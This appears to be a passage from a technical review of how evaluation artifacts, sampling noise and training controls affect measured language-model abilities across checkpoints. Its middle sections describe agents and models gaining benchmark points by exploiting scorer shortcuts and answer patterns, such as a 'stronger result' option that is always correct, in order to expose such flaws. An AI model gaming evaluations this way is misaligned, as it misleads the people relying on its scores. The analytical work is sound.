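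### Training that makes the format worse

Training can also hide an ability by making a model less likely to follow the requested format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and compared them with their base models. They prompted the models to put the answer on a separate line. If that line is missing, the scorer searches the rest of the response, which is less reliable. The table shows results for one Qwen model. The logic score is averaged over the three possible answers (true, false and unknown).

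| | Math | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, all responses | 92.9% | 82.4% | 42.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, all responses | 83.3% | 75.8% | 37.3% |
| Base model, responses with the line | 96.0% | 82.8% | 42.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, responses with the line | 95.8% | 78.8% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuned responses without the line | 18.2% | 22.9% | 46.3% |

Fine-tuning seems to lower the model's math score by 9.6 points, but the gap is only 0.2 points among responses that include the line. In commonsense and logic, the gap shrinks by about two-fifths. These comparisons have the same weakness as the one for boxed answers, since the model may omit the line more often on problems it can't solve. A later round of reinforcement learning cut the share of responses without the line from about 24% to 2.5%. Accuracy measured at checkpoints across both stages might therefore fall and recover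 while the model's mathematical ability hardly changes.

An early version of the same project's scorer ignored the requested answer line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model answered B and then explained why C was wrong, the scorer recorded C. This penalized models that discussed the other options after answering, and on one test it gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points. The lead disappeared when the scorer read the requested line first.

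Changing the prompt reversed another result. All 12 fine-tuned versions had lost points on commonsense questions, 3.0 in the headline comparison, and all had answered in the same long format. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated 300 of the questions and told the models to reply with only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. But a letter-only prompt isn't always fairer. On the logic questions, it cut the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected by chance, probably because the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve them.

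A smaller error came from number formats. Greek uses a period to separate thousands, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but the scorer read it as 17.5. This affected only five of about 1,100 math answers. It could matter more in a checkpoint study of a model learning Greek, because the scorer would start to mark correct answers wrong as the model adopted the Greek convention.

### Large gains from one instruction

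A single instruction can sometimes reproduce most of a large reported improvement without any training. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompt, its notes or the software around it, without changing the model's weights. For each gain, they picked the one rule in the rewritten material that seemed most responsible and added only that rule to the original agent. In 27 cases with a reported gain of more than three points, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

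They then fixed the scoring wherever they had found a shortcut, and the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows four tests of GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model.

| Test | Original agent | Improved agent | Original plus one rule | Original, repaired scoring | Improved, repaired scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 32.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 33.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 58.0% | 64.7% |
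| DocVQA | 61.0% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% | 77.0% | 82.8% |

On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, the scorer accepted only a bare integer, so it rejected correct answers with typesetting around them. On SpreadsheetBench, the scorer didn't calculate formulas and treated cells containing them as empty. The model's rule for that test was to write values instead of formulas. DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, required an almost exact match with the reference answer.

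If a model learned between two checkpoints to write its answers as bare integers, its AIME score could rise from 32% to about 87% with no change in its mathematical ability. The evidence is stronger than in the boxed-answer study because Zeng and colleagues graded the same model's answers with a repaired scorer and found that it could already solve about 86% of the problems.

Not every gain came from format. On HotpotQA, which requires finding and combining facts from several articles, gains of five to eight points remained after the repair, and Zeng and colleagues traced them to better searching. On HoVer, a test of checking claims against several articles, one rule recovered less than half of the gain for two of the three models. The researchers chose each rule after reading the improved material, so the experiment shows that the rule was enough to produce most of the gain, not that the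 other changes were useless.

Two of the tests contained questions that a model could answer without the intended ability. LiveMathematicianBench asks which of five mathematical statements is the strongest that can be proved. Some questions include an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option was the right answer in all 85 questions where it appeared, and it appears in 46 of the 106 test questions. A model that always chose it when it appeared and guessed on the other 60 questions would average about 58 right answers, or 55%. GPT-5.4 nano scored 29% with its original prompt, so learning to choose this option could nearly double its score.

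SearchQA supplies search results for each question and is meant to test whether a model can find the answer in them. When Zeng and colleagues removed the search results and graded answers by meaning, GPT-5.4 nano's score fell only from 84.2% to 81.9%, and two other models' scores rose slightly. A rise in SearchQA scores across training checkpoints would therefore mostly show that the model was learning facts.

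## Repeated tests of a model that has not changed

The scoring faults described above would distort a test in the same way on every run. False changes can also appear because a test gives different results when researchers repeat it on the same model. Researchers can measure how often this happens with an unchanged-model control, since any change in its results must come from the testing.

### A control for Qwen3-8B

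In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this control while comparing ways to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on math problems. The control model they call "untrained" is the base model without the further training they were studying, and it can already solve many of the problems.

They tested it on 200 problems from MATH-500, a competition math test, and on the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. They also built a borderline set of 1,163 problems that the model had solved in two to six of eight earlier attempts. On average, the base model got 83% of its answers right on MATH-500, 18% on AIME and 55% on the borderline set.

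At each checkpoint, the model wrote 128 randomly sampled answers to every problem. The share of right answers is the problem's solve rate, which Xu and colleagues converted into "solved" or "unsolved" with two thresholds:

thresholds = 0.5 ± 2 × √(1 / (4 × 128)) ≈ 0.41 and 0.59.

A problem becomes solved when its solve rate reaches 59% and unsolved when the rate falls below 41%. Between the two, it keeps its previous state. If a solved problem's rate drops from 62% to 45%, it still counts as solved. If the rate drops to 38%, the problem becomes unsolved until the rate climbs back to 59%. The gap is based on the standard error of a solve rate near 50%, where sampling variation is greatest, so chance rarely moves a problem all the way across it. The first checkpoint has no previous state, so it uses a single cutoff of 50%, and a problem that starts at 51% can become unsolved by falling just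 11 points.

Each problem then follows one of seven patterns. In the table, 1 means solved and 0 means unsolved. The last column gives the number of borderline problems in each category after one form of self-training, described below.

| Category | Example over four checkpoints | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stable correct | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 567 |
| Stable incorrect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 299 |
| Learned | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 149 |
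| Corrupted | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 103 |
| Recovered | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 25 |
| Transient | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 17 |
| Oscillating | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 |

### Different answers from the same model

Many studies take only one answer per problem, often with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, because this should give the same answer every time. Xu and colleagues tested the same model twice, without changing it, and compared the changes they measured using single greedy answers with those they measured using 128 sampled answers.

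| Problem set | Problems | Single answers: gained / lost | 128 answers: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 200 | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 |
| AIME | 60 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Borderline set | 1,163 | 100 / 120 | 4 / 5 |

Between the two MATH-500 tests, the model's single answers went from right to wrong on nine problems and from wrong to right on six. If someone had trained the model between the tests, they might have concluded that training destroyed more abilities than it created. But the solve rate on one of the "lost" problems was 90% in both tests, and on one of the "gained" problems it fell from 13% to 2%. Results changed on 7.5% of problems in this comparison, and on 8.0% and 4.5% when the team repeated it.

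Most of the variation comes from batching, in which a server processes several requests together. Grouping requests differently can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks and everything it writes afterwards. Xu and colleagues ran the 200 MATH-500 problems twice with 64 requests at a time and twice with one at a time. Results changed between runs on 16 problems with batching and on four without it (p = 0.005). The remaining changes may come from other customers' requests on the same server, which a researcher can't control.

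The gap between the two thresholds also removes many false changes. The next table shows results for the borderline set with gaps of different widths and 128 answers per problem.

| Thresholds | Unchanged model: gained / lost | Trained model: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 44 / 39 | 172 / 111 |
| 46% and 54% | 12 / 22 | 165 / 111 |
| 41% and 59% | 4 / 5 | 149 / 106 |
| 37% and 63% | 0 / 2 | 125 / 89 |

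Replacing the single threshold with two, at 41% and 59%, removes 89% of the false changes but only 10% of the changes in the trained model.

### Problems that seem newly solved

A common rule counts a problem as newly solved after training if the base model got no answers right and the trained model gets at least one right. Xu and colleagues tested the same model twice, with no training in between. In the first test, all 128 of its answers to each of 25 AIME problems were wrong. In the second, it solved seven of those problems, so the rule would have wrongly counted 28% of the 25 as newly solved.

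Each of the seven had exactly one right answer, so requiring two right answers brought the false rate to zero, but that result came from a single comparison. Xu and colleagues had 11 tests of the base model on AIME, because they tested it at the start of every training run. Comparing each test with every other, in both orders, gives 11 × 10 = 110 comparisons.

| Right answers required | False rate in the first comparison | False rate over all 110 | Highest in any comparison |
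|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

In one self-training run, the model newly solved one of 21 problems (4.8%) under the two-answer rule. That is slightly less than the 5.8% that an unchanged model produces, though it would look like a small real gain if the false rate were assumed to be zero.

The two-answer rule fails because of problems that a model can solve, but only rarely. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average. It has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts in the first test. In the second test, without having changed, it has a 47% chance of at least one right answer and a 13.5% chance of at least two.

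A few baseline tests are not enough to estimate the false rate well. Depending on which four of the 11 tests Xu and colleagues used, the estimate for the two-answer rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. With nine tests, it was always within two percentage points of 5.8%. Calculating the rate from the pooled solve rates gave 4.4%, which is too low because the calculation assumes that a problem with no right answers so far has no chance of one later.

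### Pooling the baseline tests

Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a statistical test. They pooled the 11 baseline tests, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and asked how likely the trained model's result would be if its solve rate had not risen (a one-sided Fisher exact test). Suppose the base model got 0 of 1,408 right and the trained model got 2 of 128. If nothing had changed, the probability that both right answers would fall among the last 128 is

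(128 × 127) / (1,536 × 1,535) ≈ 0.007.

For a single right answer, the probability is 128/1,536 ≈ 0.083, so luck is still a reasonable explanation. Pooling the baseline tests makes the comparison much more sensitive. With only one baseline test of 128 answers, the trained model would need seven right answers to meet a similar standard.

Each of the 60 problems could show a gain by chance, so Xu and colleagues limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those reported, to 5%. To check the method, they removed each of the 11 baseline tests from the pool in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. They found no false gains. Without the correction, a cutoff of p = 0.05 gave 13 false gains in 660 comparisons. Because this check had only 11 trials, its results are compatible with a false gain in up to 24% of such trials.

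### What survived the control

Xu and colleagues used this test to compare self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers, with distillation, in which it trains on answers from a stronger model (here OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b). They tried three forms of self-training. One trained only on answers that matched the answer key, another trained only on answers that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts, and the third used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning.

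The table shows the results on AIME. "Rarely solved" means the base model got at most five of 1,408 answers right. These 22 problems include the ten it never solved.

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems improved (of 22) | Never-solved problems improved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, three runs | +13.0 to +15.8 | 8–11 | 2–4 |
| Self-training, majority vote, three runs | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0–2 | 0–1 |
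| Self-training, answer key | +1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-training, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 | 0 |

Distillation clearly did better than the answer-key method on the rarely solved problems. It also raised accuracy more overall, which could have helped on these problems without any special effect on them. After adjusting for this overall difference in a regression, distillation still raised the odds of a right answer on rarely solved problems by a further factor of nearly seven relative to the answer-key method.

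The result for never-solved problems is inconclusive. Across all runs, distillation improved five of the ten problems and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). *Phantom Gains* states that no self-training run got more than one answer in 128 right on any of these problems. That conflicts with the paper's results table, which lists two of them as improved by self-training. Under the test used, a problem can count as improved only if at least two answers are right.

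Real losses also remained on the borderline set, where the trained model lost 106 problems under the answer-key method and 88 under the majority-vote method. An unchanged model, tested four times to match the trained model's four checkpoints, typically lost eight. More than half of the losses under each method were larger than 23.4 points, the largest change in the unchanged model's solve rates. Average accuracy would have hidden these losses, because it rose from 55.0% to 60.6% under the answer-key method. The counts don't show how much a model would forget on ordinary problems, since Xu and colleagues chose the borderline set to make changes easy to see.

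Retesting an unchanged model can't reveal evaluation errors that appear only when a model's behavior changes. Distillation seemed to make the model lose the ability to solve 177 borderline problems, more than any other method did. But the distilled model was writing longer answers, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Accuracy among finished answers rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. The unchanged model's answers did not get longer, so the control did not detect the effect of the length limit.

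The control also doesn't measure differences between training runs. For each problem it gained, the majority-vote method lost 0.55 problems in one run, 1.53 in another and 1.33 in a third.

### Re-examining a study of forgotten answers

These false changes raise doubts about earlier studies that relied on single answers. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 fine-tuned models with their base models. They used one greedy answer per question to limit random variation and reported no repeated test of an unchanged model. On MATH-500, the share of questions that the base model got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong ranged from 2.4% to 19.2%.

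The unchanged Qwen3-8B lost 9 of 200 problems (4.5%), and eight of the 13 fine-tuned models lost less than that. The figure would differ for other models and servers, and it depends on how many questions a model solves only some of the time. The unchanged model lost 10.3% on the borderline set. Losses below 5% are therefore weak evidence of forgetting. The 19.2% loss is harder to attribute to noise, especially since that model's overall accuracy fell from 46.2% to 37.6%.

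Li and colleagues also trained each of three Qwen2.5 models in two ways and tested eight checkpoints per run. On their three main tests, the share of questions that a model got right at some checkpoint but wrong at the last one ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. The abstract describes these figures as shares of the final errors, but in the tables they are shares of all questions. In the run with the highest figure, the model got 81.4% of questions right at least once and 25.3% right at the end, so the figure would be 75% as a share of the final errors.

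That run used GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. A model that guessed at random at each of the eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once but 25% right at the last checkpoint, so it would appear to forget 65%. The 56.1% figure is therefore not good evidence of forgetting. Guessing could also explain much of the other five results on this test, which ranged from 38.9% to 52.0%.

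The MATH-500 results are harder to dismiss because the model has to write the answer. Suppose an unchanged model has a 50% chance of being right on each of 15% of the questions and always gets the same result on the rest. Two tests would disagree on 7.5% of the questions, as in *Phantom Gains*. Over eight tests, the model would get 7.4% of the questions right at least once but wrong on the last test. In the six training runs, that figure was 6.4% for one run and between 14.2% and 29.8% for the other five. At least some of the losses in those five runs are probably real, unless small changes in the weights make single answers much less stable than repeated tests of one model suggest.

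In a later, more convincing experiment, Li and colleagues collected 64 answers per problem, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over eight checkpoints. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC (another math competition) and 4 on AIME 2025. Eight copies of the same model would give no gain on average, so the checkpoints probably differed in which problems they could solve. But the problem sets are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 19 points is about six of them.

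### Coding tasks solved after eight failures

Luck can also produce a first success after many failures. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tested a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on 128 tasks that involved fixing reported problems in public Python projects. The agent attempted each task eight times. It solved ten tasks every time, 35 some of the time and 83 never.

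Two modified versions of the agent, both using the same model, also attempted each task four times. One edited files differently, and the other added a step handled by a second agent. Together, they solved seven of the 83 tasks at least once.

Nguyen attributes the seven newly solved tasks to luck rather than to the modifications. The successes came in only 10 of 664 runs, and an agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. If about 12 of the 83 tasks had a true success rate of 10% and the rest had a rate of zero, eight more attempts at each task would produce, on average, about ten successes spread over about seven tasks. Running the original agent another eight times on each task would test this explanation more directly.

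The agent's total score was much steadier than its results on individual tasks. The original version succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, a difference of 1.17 percentage points.

### How many items a test needs

The number of items limits how small a change a test can detect. If a score is near 50% and the n items are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

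The margin for the difference between two separate scores is √2 times the margin for a single score. The last column of the table gives the true change that a study would detect 80% of the time.

| Items | Margin for one score | Margin for a difference | Change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | ±23.1 points | 33 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±13.9 | 20 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±6.2 | 9 |
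| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 | 6 |

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. Small tests had guided the choice of checkpoints, which favors those with lucky scores. Verma recommends 500 questions and suggests that this is enough to detect a five-point gap between checkpoints. If the two scores are independent, 500 questions are too few, because the margin of error for their difference is 6.2 points. A larger test also can't correct for differences in procedure. One checkpoint averaged 30.8% in one 500-question evaluation and 23.1% in another, and Verma has not established why.

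Using the same items at every checkpoint reduces noise because many items give the same result each time. If the 512 runs in Nguyen's experiment were independent, the standard deviation of the agent's score would be 1.75 points, but the variation within tasks implies only 1.01 points. The smaller figure applies to repeated runs on the same tasks, and scores on new tasks could vary more. An unchanged-model control that reuses its items may likewise underestimate the variation on new items.

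A baseline that scores low by chance can make several gains appear at once. In another of Nguyen's experiments, five modified agents all beat the original on 48 tasks, the best by 6.2 points. The original happened to score slightly lower in that session than in two others, which made all five look better. On new tasks, the best of the five scored 0.35 points below the original. In a checkpoint study, a starting checkpoint that scored low by chance would make every later checkpoint look like an improvement.

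More answers per item cannot fully replace more items. Xu and colleagues also tested whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With ten prompts, refusals seemed to fall by 10 points under one method. With 50 prompts and four answers to each, three tests of the same saved checkpoints from another method gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so 200 answers to 50 prompts give less information than answers to 200 different prompts. The team estimates that the larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more.

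Counting gained and lost problems requires even more problems, because only those near the threshold are likely to be gained or lost. To compare the losses from two self-training methods, Xu and colleagues needed about 249 changes per method. A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 changes, so the borderline set has more than a thousand problems.

### Averaging answers and checkpoints

Sampling many answers to each problem reduces the noise in its measured solve rate. If the true solve rate is 50%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 50 percentage points with one answer and 4.4 points with 128.

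In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of several recent checkpoints, a method called checkpoint merging, and tested the resulting model with repeated sampling. If the random variation is independent across N checkpoints, merging them divides its variance by N. To measure how steadily scores rose during pretraining, they used a rank correlation that equals 1 when every checkpoint scores higher than all earlier ones.

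| Test | One checkpoint, one answer | Five merged checkpoints | Repeated sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The combination beat the original method on all four tests, but merging alone made the HumanEval scores less steady. In a separate comparison with four merged checkpoints, scores became steadier on 13 of 14 tests, with MMLU the exception.

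A steadier curve can still show the wrong onset. Every fall in a score counts as noise in the correlation, including real ones like the early dip on the name task in Pythia models. Merging can also blur or delay a sudden gain, because the first merged models after it still include weights from before it. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, each merged model combined four checkpoints saved 25 billion tokens apart, and so spanned 75 billion tokens.

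Their form of repeated sampling has a different drawback. It estimates pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 answers is right, which can make a rare success look like a common one. A problem with a solve rate of 5% has a pass@16 of 56%. Wang and colleagues give the approximate variance of a pass@k estimate from n answers as

k²(1 − p)^(2(k−1)) × p(1 − p) / n,

where p is the solve rate. With 64 answers and a solve rate of 5%, the standard deviation of pass@16 is about 20 points, compared with 2.7 points for the plain average of the same answers. Pass@16 also rises faster as the model improves, so the larger variation doesn't make it useless. But the reduction in noise comes from sampling many answers, and counting one success in 16 as a pass adds nothing to it.

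## Training experiments that check whether a jump is real

Repeated tests can show that a jump is larger than the noise in an evaluation, but they can't show whether the model itself changed suddenly. To find out, researchers can alter the model or its training and see whether the jump moves or disappears. Most of these experiments use small models.

### Moving later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

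Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In their main task, the prompt is a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and the model has to supply the missing number. They tested the final checkpoint first. If its most probable next token was correct, they ran a binary search for the first checkpoint that passed, and recorded the onset as the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before it.

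Such a search can go wrong if a model passes by luck or later loses the ability. The team reports checking that models didn't go back to wrong answers, but gives no figures for this check. The probability of the correct token is better evidence of a sudden change. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article about the same experiments, reports that in one 410-million-parameter model this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6. The rise came between two neighboring checkpoints, which are usually 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run, so it could still have been gradual within that interval.

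The team then looked for the cause in the model's attention patterns. An attention head's pattern is the set of weights it assigns, for each token, to that token and the ones before it. The team ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that passed and recorded every head's pattern. They then ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the later checkpoint's and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. After picking the 16 heads whose replacement patterns raised the correct token's probability most, they replaced several patterns at once.

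This recovered most of the later model's gain. On the number task, two heads were enough. Before the jump, both spread their attention almost evenly; afterward, one attended to the previous token and the other to the number the model should copy. The method also worked on three other tasks: completing a word that appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about Mary and John.

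The earlier checkpoint could already produce the right number once its attention went to the right place. This is good evidence against a faulty test, since only the model's attention changed and the prompt and scoring stayed the same. The size of the recovery is less certain because the team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery. This favors heads that happened to help on that prompt.

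### More than one prompt

Baherwani and colleagues measured these results on single prompts because different prompts for the same task had different onsets. An average over many prompts could therefore rise gradually even if the model's answer to each one changed suddenly.

An appendix tests whether different prompts at least depend on the same heads. It covers the seven of ten 410-million-parameter models that could copy every sample. The counts for each model are consistent with comparing two prompts that have 16 important heads each. The two lists shared between two and ten heads, with an average of six. The team measured overlap by dividing the number of shared heads by the number that appear on either list, so ten shared heads give 10/22, or 0.455. The overlap averaged 0.229, compared with 0.048 for randomly chosen heads, but it was only 0.067 in one model.

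The appendix supports the idea that copying relies on partly shared mechanisms. It doesn't report when the change began for each prompt, so it doesn't show how gradual the average across prompts would be. The experiments are strong evidence that a model's answer to one prompt can change abruptly, but not that the whole ability to copy appeared at once.

### Tasks with a known attention pattern

The team also built a task in which they knew the right attention pattern in advance. A one-layer model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 output bits. Each output bit depends on three input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For example, if the three are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0.

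The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped sharply, at a different time for each bit. One drop came between steps 2,500 and 3,000, just as two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the correct input bits. Raising the attention scores of the correct bits from the start removed the plateaus. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, a model with this change finished learning in under 1,000 steps, while one without it made almost no progress in 10,000.

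The task helps explain the plateau. If a model uses only two of the three relevant bits, the third is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the correct output is too. The model's loss can't fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 until it uses all three, so even a continuous score gives no partial credit. Sixteen bits contain C(16, 3) = 560 sets of three and C(16, 8) = 12,870 sets of eight, which fits the finding that the task is hardest to learn with an intermediate number of relevant bits. Most language tasks offer more partial clues, so they may produce less abrupt gains.

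A sudden drop in loss can also follow gradual change inside the model. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks and found that their attention moved gradually toward the right pattern before the loss fell.

Changing the architecture can also move an onset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments by Olsson and colleagues (2022) on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Induction normally takes two layers. A head in one layer attends to the previous token, and a head in a later layer uses that information to find what followed the same token last time. Induction appeared abruptly in their models, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. When they changed the architecture so that one layer could do both jobs, one-layer models learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models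 made the transition sooner. These shifts tie the onset to a particular mechanism, and a trivial or frozen test item could not explain them.

### Runs in which the ability cannot form

Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token's probability depends on the token before it, and compared ordinary models with ones in which induction could not form. The thirty ordinary models had two layers and the same settings but different seeds, and their training text contained repeated passages. Ten others trained on text with no repetition, so they had nothing from which to learn induction. The last five had only one layer, which is too few for induction to form.

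A model met the onset rule when its copy advantage, a measure of how much repetition improves its predictions, reached 2 nats at two consecutive tests. A nat is a unit of natural log-probability, so a 2-nat gain makes the right token about 7.4 times (e²) as probable. All 30 ordinary models met the rule, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and none of the 15 blocked models did.

Any onset in a blocked run is false because the model can't learn the tested capability, so these runs measure the false-onset rate directly. They can also catch errors that an unchanged-model control misses, because a blocked model keeps learning everything else. If researchers remove all examples of subject-verb agreement from the training text and the model's score on an agreement test still jumps, the model must be passing by another route, such as word frequency or a newly learned answer format. A blocked run can't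 expose an item with a wrong answer key, since the model should fail that item anyway. With no false onsets in 15 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

A rule based on half of a run's maximum would fail this check, because it would assign an onset to every blocked run with a score above zero.

Howe had dropped that rule because of outliers, one of them in Pythia. Copy advantage there rose from 0.022 nats to 9.7 between neighboring checkpoints, so a single late test at 20 nats would raise the threshold from 4.85 to 10 and move the onset to the outlier. An absolute threshold of 2 nats would not move. (The jump in Pythia is large on a continuous score, but the two checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000, so training nearly doubled between them.)

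### A warning sign that appeared in every blocked run

Howe also looked for an internal change that would predict induction, and measured first-layer attention to the previous token because induction depends on it. In the 30 ordinary models, the score for this attention crossed 0.10 a median of 975 steps before induction began. Models that crossed earlier also tended to gain induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. In the ten models trained without repetition, the score never exceeded 0.061, so the 0.10 threshold gave no false alarms.

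That test was too easy. In the first language, a model can predict ordinary text from the current token alone, so attending to the previous token helps only with repeated passages. Removing the repetition removed both induction and the reason for the warning sign to appear. Howe therefore built a second language in which the previous token also helps predict ordinary text. All ten blocked models trained on this language crossed the threshold between steps 650 and 4,400, although none could learn induction.

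The new rule gave an alarm only when attention to the previous token and an early rise in copy advantage both appeared at the same test. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, and in ten ordinary runs its alarm came a median of 1,900 steps before the onset. With only ten blocked runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

A blocked run is a strict control only if the model still learns the related skills it normally would. For a grammar test, for example, the altered training text should keep the usual word frequencies and sentence lengths. Otherwise the blocked model may fail for reasons unrelated to grammar, and items that can be answered without grammar will look like valid tests of it.

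### Equal scores, different results after training

Two checkpoints with the same score can differ greatly in how much they learn from further training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B for 500 steps each, using reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems with a reward for each correct answer. The table shows accuracy on 200 test problems before this training and after it, for four runs with different seeds.

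| Pretraining tokens | Before | Average after | Lowest and highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% and 2% |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% and 8.5% |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 31.1% | 16.5% and 55% |
| 1,259 billion | 2.0% | 49.4% | 1.5% and 72.5% |
| 1,469 billion | 2.5% | 17.0% | 12% and 19.5% |
| 3,896 billion | 2.5% | 82.0% | 61.5% and 90.5% |

At 462 and 839 billion tokens, the model got seven of the 200 problems right. After further training, the best runs from these checkpoints scored 8.5% and 55%, respectively. Comparing the best runs exaggerates the difference, but the averages are also far apart, and all four runs from the later checkpoint beat all four from the earlier one. If the checkpoints didn't differ, that would happen only one time in 70. The trend is uneven, with a fall at 1,469 billion tokens.

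Without the extra training, scores stayed between 0% and 9% at all 25 pretraining checkpoints tested. A study of these checkpoints alone would find no onset during pretraining, even though the model was becoming much easier to teach.

Answer format probably doesn't explain the difference between the two checkpoints. In another task with the same kind of answer line, the model reads invented facts about people and cities and says where someone lives. The 462-billion-token checkpoint scored 3% on this task before training and at least 97% afterwards in both runs, so it could learn the format. However, rewarding correct answers can also teach a model arithmetic, so the results show that the later checkpoint was readier to learn, but not that it could already solve the problems.

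### Rewards assigned by coin flip

To separate revealing an ability from teaching it, Mao and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards. Each answer had the same chance of a reward whether it was right or wrong:

P(reward | right) = P(reward | wrong) = 1/2.

The rewards therefore contained no information about which answers were correct. Any improvement had to come from the starting model, the prompts or luck.

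With random rewards, the 462- and 839-billion-token checkpoints reached at most 4.5% and 4%, so this test found no hidden ability in either. None of 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints reached 50%, but 15 of 96 runs from mid-training checkpoints ended at 50% or above. Mid-training is a later stage that uses more carefully chosen text, including school math problems. The first mid-training checkpoint started at 13.5%. Four of the eight runs from it ended between 59% and 77.5%, while two others fell to 5% or less.

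A further experiment used the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%. The team replaced each math question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no score rose above 23%. Nothing in this training could have taught the model arithmetic, so the best run must have drawn on something the model had already learned.

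Part of the gain may still come from how the model writes its answers. The scorer looks for an answer in several forms and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response, so a model that solves a problem and then keeps writing could lose the point. When the team required the requested answer line, all 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards may only make the model produce its correct answers more reliably.

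Results also varied so much that you could learn little about a checkpoint from one or two runs. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. A gain under random rewards is good evidence that a low score hid some usable skill, but the lack of a gain is weak evidence that the skill was absent.

### Stored information that a model cannot use

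Researchers can also search for hidden learning by reading a model's internal states. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained models with about 78,000 parameters to remember pairs of tokens mixed in with many irrelevant ones. The model later saw the first token of a pair and had to give the second. Accuracy stayed near 3% for hundreds or thousands of steps. In some runs it then rose sharply to 90% or more, while in others it stayed low until training ended.

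The models keep their memory in a matrix. Aquino-Michaels trained a linear decoder to recover the second token of a pair from this matrix, then tested the decoder on new sequences. In 13 failed models, whose accuracy was about 3% to 14%, the decoder recovered 52.3% of the pairs. When given the first token of the wrong pair, it recovered only 5.2%, so it wasn't just guessing common answers.

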